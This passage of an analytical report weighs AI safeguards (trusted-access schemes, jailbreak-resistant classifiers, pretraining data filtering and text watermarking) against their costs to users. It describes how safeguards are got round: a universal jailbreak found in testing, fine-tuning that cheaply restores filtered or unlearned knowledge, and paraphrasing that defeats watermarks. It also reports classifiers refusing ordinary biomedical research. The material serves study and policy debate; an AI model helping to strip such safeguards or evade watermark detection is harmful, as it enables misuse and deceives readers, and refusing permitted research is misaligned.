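Such schemes suit large institutions best. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an academic describes refusals of what they consider ordinary biomedical research. They argue that access shouldn't depend on belonging to a selected institution, and that this is a particular problem for scientists in Brazil and other countries. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it approves or how often approved researchers are still blocked,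 so it is not known how much the schemes help.

Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse. When it released Fable 5, it applied the same period to the data of that model's business customers, most of whom had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks on data stored by the customer instead, which could restore most of this privacy for firms able to use it.

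### From failed jailbreaks to prevented attacks

The tests of Constitutional Classifiers measure how well a system resists a particular group of testers, who worked for limited prizes and knew what they had to extract. A state laboratory would have more time and money than these testers, while a lone amateur would probably have less skill. The results also go out of date as attackers learn. By the time Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants in its reward programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

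Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate uplift from their test results. In it, making a weapon takes $N$ steps, and an attacker must succeed at every one. With an unguarded AI model, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success at each step. With the classifiers, the attacker still gets a full answer, and the same 95 per cent chance, for 60 per cent of the steps. For the other 40 per cent, the attacker gets half the detail and has a 50 per cent chance. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 per cent.

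The attacker's chance of success falls from about 8 per cent to about two in a million over 50 steps, but only from 60 to 7 per cent over ten. The benefit depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again. They offer the model as an illustration, and it leaves out how many people would try, for which forecasts are much less certain.

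Attackers could also switch to a different model, so a filter on one company's product may send some of them elsewhere instead of stopping them. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models, and three failed to refuse even prompts designed for every model to refuse. A filter does the most good on a model that can help attackers in ways its rivals can't, which is roughly why Anthropic guards Fable 5 more heavily than its older models. Anyone can switch off a separate filter on an open-weight model, so the developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself.

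Real cases are hard to interpret even when a developer finds them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who might have been using Claude for work on biological weapons (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports some scepticism about the claim. As Tom's Guide points out, a legitimate scientist could have asked many of the same questions. Even if Anthropic judged these people's intentions correctly, nobody knows whether they would have built anything with Claude's help, or whether they carried on without it.

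## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Classifiers do little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can switch them off. They can also undo its refusal training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Developers have tried "unlearning", a group of methods for removing knowledge from a finished model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

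An open release is also irreversible. Anthropic could fix the universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4 because every request went through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it and pass it on. Fine-tuning also gets cheaper every year, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to hold up against later users with better tools than anyone has at release.

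Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Filtering the text before training avoids that problem.

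### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test, in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. They used some of the filtered text twice so that every model had the same amount of training.

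The filter first searched for keywords, such as "pathogen", that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data. A small classifier could then separate risky text from ordinary biology in the rest.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents used in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final part, which uses more specialised text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

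Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train a model, and the keyword search took far less. The filtering is done only once. If training cost 100 million dollars, the classifier would add 830,000 dollars, or less than a thousandth of a cent for each of 500 billion requests.

O'Brien and colleagues evaluated the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, while random guessing should score 25, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

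The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The protection also survived fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore less likely to remove the protection by accident.

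Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 steps costs only about 50 dollars in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good training text would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Dangerous text might be even harder to assemble, but they did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

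### Dangerous information supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested filtered models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing for a novice who needs help understanding ten papers and working out how they fit together.

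Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summaries. But none of the defences worked when the team combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attempts to make them produce it. They suspect this is because being rude requires no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents.

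### What "no observed loss" can mean

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to the material they removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes slightly further and says that filtering has "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks". Whether that is true depends on which tasks count as unrelated and how small a loss the tests can detect.

The team used four standard tests. MMLU has exam questions on 57 subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense about everyday situations, and LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage. The team split MMLU into two groups, one with 53 subjects outside biology and one with high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio.

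For two models that each answer about half of $n$ questions correctly, a difference in scores has to exceed roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 13,000 questions, about the number in the 53 other subjects, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. With 450, about the number in high-school and college biology, it is 6.5 points. The true limits are probably lower, because both models answer the same questions, but a loss of a few points in ordinary biology could easily go unnoticed.

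Even a loss too small for these tests to detect could matter. In the earlier examples, a 1 per cent loss of quality was about as bad for the average user as false refusals from Anthropic's current classifiers.

The models were also weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A model at that level has barely learned advanced biology, so the same filter might do more damage to a frontier model, which would otherwise learn more of it.

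*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. At the chosen setting, the score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly at that setting, but stricter settings lowered them, mainly in chemistry and biology.

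Biologists who need the removed information lose the most. One sample question in WMDP-Bio is about which virus-based carriers deliver genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. People developing gene therapies need to know this too. A filtered model's wrong answer counts as a success on the test, but it is less useful to them.

Users may not notice this loss. A biologist who is wrongly refused an answer knows to look elsewhere, but one who asks a model with a gap in its knowledge may get a confident wrong answer. Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their filters for approved laboratories, but an open-weight developer cannot restore the missing knowledge for them in the same way. A laboratory can give the model the relevant papers or fine-tune it, but so can an attacker.

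### Filtering words instead of documents

Users should lose less when a filter keeps more of the harmless text. If an article about greenhouse farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They first labelled a sample of text using a larger model's internal activations, then trained a small classifier to label the rest. The classifier read the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" means different things in an article about flu and one about computers. In one version, the model being trained could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them.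 A stricter version replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

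However, putting the knowledge back took far less than 7,000 times as much work. In the largest models, undoing the stricter method took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over the safeguards they tested. The two teams used different models, safeguards and measures of recovery, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the durability of document filtering depends heavily on how researchers test it.

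Token filtering slightly lowered multiple-choice test scores in biology, which is close to the filtered material, but had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Models trained with filtering sometimes gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

A developer can reduce that danger by teaching the model to refuse questions about the subject removed from its training data. After such training, the model with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more non-medical questions. The model with document filtering refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering therefore seems much better than document filtering for ordinary users, at least in models of this size.

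Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore by also suppressing it during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

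### Filtering in protein models

Some of the most important models for biology are protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of biological models usually publish their parameters, and some already filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

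In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a study testing how well filtering training data works. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. The broadest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it.

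Maiwald and colleagues give better evidence than O'Brien and colleagues that the loss is negligible. Maiwald's team used an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is smaller than a stated limit, rather than only whether a change can be detected. The change in prediction error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 units, reliably below the limit of 0.02. In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 units. But the team trained each model only once, so random differences between training runs could explain part of these results.

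The effect also varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in prediction error. Predictions of mutation effects barely changed for the family that includes influenza. HIV researchers would therefore probably lose more than flu researchers, and the public would gain little protection against someone trying to modify a flu virus.

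A narrower filter might leave many virologists' work unharmed. In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 per cent of the data and raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 units. The widest removed 42 times as much data but raised the error only 1.6 times as much.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins cheaply restored the lost performance at every model size. The table gives the computation needed to bring prediction error back to its level without filtering. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning costs 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model, and the costs in the other rows are calculated at the same rate.

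| Model size (parameters) | Computation to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | 1 to 1.50 dollars |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | 14 to 15 dollars |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | 47 to 79 dollars |

The cost rises quickly with model size, so filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger ones. For now, it mostly stops people who can't or won't fine-tune a model. The missing data is also easier to get than instructions for making a weapon, because most viral protein sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

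### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering removes the knowledge for every user. To offer virology knowledge only to approved laboratories, a developer has to train two models, which is extremely expensive at frontier scale. Researchers are trying to get both versions from a single training run by confining the knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an early version of a method that trained a model on Wikipedia and then erased its knowledge of biology. This gave a better trade-off between removing that knowledge and preserving the rest than filtering out the biology articles before training, or using a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

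Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small modules to each layer of a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input and $E_i$ is a module. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if off. The first module holds general knowledge and stays on. The other four can be on or off in any combination, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

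When the model trains on a virology paper, the general module and the virology module both help with the prediction. The virology module always learns from the paper, but the general module does so only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can delete before publishing the model.

Deleting a module from an 800-million-parameter model worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. The method took a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models, and it still worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It made the layers at most 10 per cent larger, which could slightly raise the cost of each request.

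The method has a clear advantage over filtering when only some of the text is labelled, as is likely with text collected from the internet. Roland and colleagues labelled half of their data and measured how much a model still knew about the subjects it was meant not to learn, on a scale where 1 matches a model trained on everything. The score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with the modules. The modules probably did better because the virology module, once specialised, also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

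A score of 0.60 means the model still predicts text on these subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. Much of that ability is probably general skill with scientific English, but the model is far from completely ignorant of the subjects. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge with only about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and a determined attacker could use far more.

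The main benefit for users would be that approved virologists could keep a fully capable model while the public version stays safe to release. Virologists without approval would still lose out, as they do under the exemption schemes for classifiers. The developer would also have to guard the complete version closely, because a leak, like a release, could not be undone.

No company is known to use the method in a product. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls its results preliminary. It says that none of the company's production models use the method and that they may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

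### What developers disclose

Several frontier developers say they filter their pretraining data, but they publish little about the results. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs do some basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic, but they found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result.

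OpenAI says it filtered the training text for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from August 2025, for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how people might misuse the models, adds that the company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible, and the result stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter, which might also have stayed below the threshold.

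OpenAI describes its filtering for GPT-5 only in general terms, giving sexual content involving minors as an example of what it tries to exclude. Anthropic has published more about the effect of filtering than most developers, because Chen and colleagues compared models trained with and without a filter. But those models were experimental, so the figures don't show how much filtering has changed any version of Claude.

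Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep such details private because of competition and worries about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. A developer could publish the share of documents it removed and the change in test scores without revealing much about the rest of its data. Biologists could then judge whether a model was suitable for their work.

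Outsiders also need to know which developers don't filter, since attackers can switch to an unfiltered model. These researchers do not cite the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, though those companies may filter too.

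## Marking AI-written text so that others can recognise it

Developers may want to leave text written by older AI models out of their training data, which requires recognising it. Teachers reading essays and shoppers reading reviews also need to recognise AI-written text. None of them can do this reliably by eye, because good AI prose looks too much like human prose.

A developer can help other people recognise AI-written text by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the words that its model chooses. A watermark doesn't block any requests, so it causes no false refusals, but users may no longer be able to pass off the model's answers as their own writing.

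### How a detector finds the pattern

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each partly at random from several likely candidates. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a pattern in these picks. A program uses the previous token and a secret key to choose which tokens in the vocabulary to favour, then makes them more likely to be picked. The favoured set changes at every step, so no single word becomes suspiciously common.

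The boost multiplies the odds of a favoured token by $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a number the developer sets. If $\delta$ is 2, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. If the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and only "large" gets the boost, the chance of "large" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After "Barack", however, the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent. Even if every alternative gets the boost, the chance of a different word rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent.

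Anyone with the key can work out which tokens had the boost and count them, without access to the model. The test is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of favoured tokens in the text, $T$ is the total number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that gets the boost at each step. Chance alone would produce about $\gamma T$ favoured tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually differs from $\gamma T$ by chance.

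Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 favoured ones, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. An unmarked text of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of the square root of 50, or 7.07. The surplus of 30 gives a $z$ of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as marked if $z$ exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts. Their detector identified 98.4 per cent of about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens from a small open-weight model. These passages contained almost 160 favoured tokens on average.

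### Short, predictable and rewritten text

A short text contains too few tokens for reliable detection. If 65 per cent of the tokens are favoured, as in the example, $z$ is 2.1 for 50 tokens and 8.5 for 800. At the same percentage, a text has to be four times as long to double $z$.

Predictable text is hard to mark at any length because the model has few real choices to make. Entropy measures how much choice there is at each step:

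$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. An even choice between "big" and "large" has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice after "Barack", with "Obama" at 99.9 per cent and one alternative, has about 0.011 bits. The model would need almost 90 choices like that to get as much room for a watermark as "big" or "large" gives it in one. Calculations, famous quotations and much computer code consist largely of such choices.

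Rewriting weakens the mark because the new words come from someone without the key and match it only by chance. Changing a token also alters the division for the next token. If someone changed a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token example at random, the expected count would fall from 130 to about 117 and $z$ to 2.4, well below the threshold.

OpenAI's published tests of its watermark, textGrain, show all three weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on subjects such as psychology, and in about 95 per cent of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, a separate test on 400-token passages found that replacing 10 per cent of the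 words with synonyms cut detection from about 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent.

These rates are lower than Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 98.4 per cent, even though OpenAI allowed the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, over 300 times the rate in the 2023 test. One likely reason is that textGrain can use only a set share of the entropy at each step, a limit that *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) calls an entropy budget. The limit protects the writing but makes the watermark harder to detect. The next word may also be more predictable in OpenAI's current models than in the small model used in the 2023 test, which would leave less room for any watermark.

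### Google's test on 20 million answers

Boosting some words can make a text slightly worse, because the model sometimes writes its second-best word. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) introduced a method that keeps the model's usual probabilities but settles each choice with the key instead of a random number. Over a long text, "big" and "large" still appear equally often, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die.

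Google tested the method, SynthID-Text, on users of its Gemini chatbot. It added the watermark to some answers, left it out of others and found no statistically significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The results, published in *Nature* in October 2024, cover about 20 million answers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). A separate study, in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side, also found no statistically significant difference.

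How small a difference the live test could detect depends on how often users rate answers. Suppose half the answers carried the mark and 1 per cent of all answers got a thumbs-down. The two groups' rates would then have to differ by more than roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000{,}000}}$$

or 0.009 percentage points. If the watermark ruined one answer in 1,000 and a tenth of the affected users clicked thumbs-down because of it, the rate would rise by 0.01 points, and Google might just have noticed. It would have missed damage to one answer in 10,000. But if an answer is worth ten cents, as in the earlier examples, damage that rare costs the average user only a thousandth of a cent per request.

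That is good evidence that the average loss is negligible, but weaker evidence about accuracy, since people may give a thumbs-up to a well-written answer that is wrong. An average over all of Gemini's traffic could also hide a larger loss in one language or kind of writing.

Watermarking's other drawbacks for users also appear small, judging by what two companies say about their own products. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, says the watermark needs no extra tokens, barely affects speed and contains nothing that identifies the user. OpenAI reports little or no difference in its models' test scores with textGrain switched on.

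Many users were unconvinced when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the most prominent complaint was that it would inevitably make computer code worse. Anthropic replies that the watermark has no effect where only one token will work, and that in code it mostly affects things like comments. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with major developers.

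### From OpenAI's shelved watermark to textGrain

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text much earlier. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated an earlier watermark for roughly two years, and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project told the paper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

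In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, according to a passage of the Journal's article quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI also asked ChatGPT's users, who were less keen. Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark. Digital Trends reports that 30 per cent would switch to a different model, while The Decoder (2024) reports that nearly a third would be put off. Search Engine Journal's version is probably closer to the truth, because The Decoder's account is consistent with it. However, people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do.

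Besides fear of losing users, OpenAI cited the watermark's technical limits as a reason for waiting. It said at the time that the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that translation and wholesale rewording weakened it.

Several large developers now mark AI-written text or have promised to. Google marks text that people generate in the Gemini app and on its website, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Anthropic promised that every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 would mark its text at launch, and that older models would follow. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

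OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would add the textGrain watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. Companies elsewhere that build products on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have confirmed that the EU rollout was complete. Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice, though in mid-August Search Engine Journal found no specific policy from either company on marking text.

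### Whether losing the chance to deceive is a cost

A watermark costs users almost nothing unless one counts the loss to those who would rather hide that they used AI. Suppose that 30 per cent of users would each lose 2 dollars in value a month, and that every user sends 300 requests a month. The average loss would be 60 cents a month, or 0.2 cents per request, which is almost twice the estimated cost of Anthropic's current weapons classifiers.

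There is a good case for counting what users lose when a developer marks its text. Users think they are losing something, and some would pay to avoid it. If they leave, the developer also loses their business. In August, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* predicted that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers" unless its main rivals marked their text too.

Many people who don't mention using AI aren't deceiving anyone in a way that matters. A tenant may use a chatbot to write to a landlord in a second language, and the landlord has no particular right to know. A press office may ask Claude to tidy up a draft that its staff wrote, and the text could then carry an AI signature, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out. Such writers could lose readers if their text is marked as AI-written. According to Uuk,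 Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it.

The argument against counting the loss to users who pass off AI-written text as their own is that they gain at somebody else's expense. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay gets a mark the teacher wouldn't otherwise have given. If that mark counts as a benefit of the product, the user cost of protecting teachers rises as more students cheat. The formula for user cost leaves out refusals of harmful requests for much the same reason.

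It seems fairest to count the tenant's loss and not the student's, but a developer can't tell how many users resemble each, and the survey doesn't show this either. Digital Trends reports that 69 per cent of ChatGPT's users expected a detection tool to be unreliable and to lead to false accusations of cheating. Some of the 30 per cent may have had nothing to hide but feared being accused, and that harm should count whichever view one takes.

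### Writers wrongly accused

A detector will sometimes flag text that a person wrote without AI. A million human-written essays would produce about 30 false alarms at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold, and 10,000 at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate OpenAI used in its tests. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would miss more AI-written text.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 100 of them written by chatbots. At the rates OpenAI reported, the detector would flag 95 of the chatbot essays and nine of the 900 written by students, so about one in twelve of the accused students would be innocent.

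In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, the same pair of tokens always gives the same result, so a person who keeps repeating a phrase might produce a high count by accident and have their writing mistaken for AI text. The researchers suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

Teachers already use software that guesses from a text's style whether AI wrote it, without needing a watermark key. People have also made false accusations without watermarks. According to Digital Trends, a professor at Texas A&M University wrongly failed an entire class for supposedly using ChatGPT. A watermark test with a strict threshold would probably be safer than a guess from style. A suspicious teacher may still run both checks, though, because a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

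A teacher can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. If a student writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the full watermark. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Some OpenAI employees worried in 2024 that detection would stigmatise people who use AI because English isn't their first language, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*.

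Light proofreading is less of a problem. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) objects that Claude's watermark marks text that the model only proofread, which EU law exempts from marking. Anthropic replies that a few corrections usually contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected. Both can be right, since the watermark is easier to detect in a long document with many corrections than in a short email.

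### What readers, teachers and later users gain

Readers can't see a text watermark, so they benefit only if a website or an app checks the text and shows them the result. Pasquarelli's evidence suggests that many readers would treat the text differently if they knew AI had written it, but it doesn't show that text watermarks have protected anyone from being misled. People who run scams or propaganda campaigns have the strongest reason to use a model that doesn't watermark its text.

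Teachers could benefit most directly, because they have a particular text and want to know whether AI wrote it. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian report, predicts that ordinary users will notice the most change in education and the checking of intellectual work. It argues that students who hand in a chatbot's answer unchanged now take a much bigger risk. This is plausible, but no classroom study appears to have measured whether watermarks reduce cheating, and the students most likely to be caught are those who edit least.

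Marking AI-written text could benefit later users because developers train new models on text from the web, and older models write a growing share of it. Models tend to repeat common phrases and facts and leave out rare ones, so successive generations trained on one another's output could become narrower and less accurate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that AI-written text is often worse training material than human text and that developers need to find and exclude it. They give this as a reason for their work but do not test it.

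*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes models trained on marked text. The watermark's $z$-score fell from 20 in the training text to about 6 in the new model's output, still above the detection threshold of 4. A developer may therefore be able to tell that another model learned from its text. The result doesn't show whether training on marked text made the new model worse.

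Watermarks work well for filtering training data because mistakes do little damage. If a filter wrongly discards 1 per cent of human-written pages, the developer loses a little training data and nobody is accused of cheating. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out a larger share of its models' training text without obvious harm to unrelated abilities. A developer can also filter out its own models' text without sharing its key, but it needs other companies' detectors to filter out those companies' text.

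### Other developers and closed detectors

Each developer's key can detect only text generated by that developer's models. Anthropic's detector can't recognise an essay from ChatGPT, so a teacher has to run each essay through every company's detector, and each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If five detectors each independently flag 1 per cent of human-written texts by mistake, a human-written essay has almost a 5 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one.

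A shared watermarking standard would help others recognise AI-written text. *WaterJudge* (2024) suggests that models that split text into tokens in the same way could follow an agreed convention, so that one detector would work for all of them. In July 2026, Google named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in watermarking that works across companies' systems.

Students can also switch to a chatbot that doesn't mark its text. Suppose 100 students hand in AI-written essays, 60 of them written with chatbots that mark their text, and detectors catch 54 of those 60 (90 per cent). If half of the 60 students switch to an unmarked chatbot, the detectors catch only 27. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark on their own computer. The benefit therefore depends on how many developers take part and how many users who want to hide their use of AI switch to unmarked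 models.

Even if every developer watermarked its text, this would do little for a teacher who couldn't test for the watermark. OpenAI, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, gives access to its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service that other companies' software could use.

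Keeping the detector private has some advantages. If anyone can use it, people who want to hide the mark can check whether they have succeeded. OpenAI also worried in 2024 that outsiders might work out the watermark and build tools to remove it, according to Digital Trends. A compromise would be to give schools, publishers and websites accounts that limit how many texts each can test. They would still have to treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof.

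### Marking duties in the EU and California

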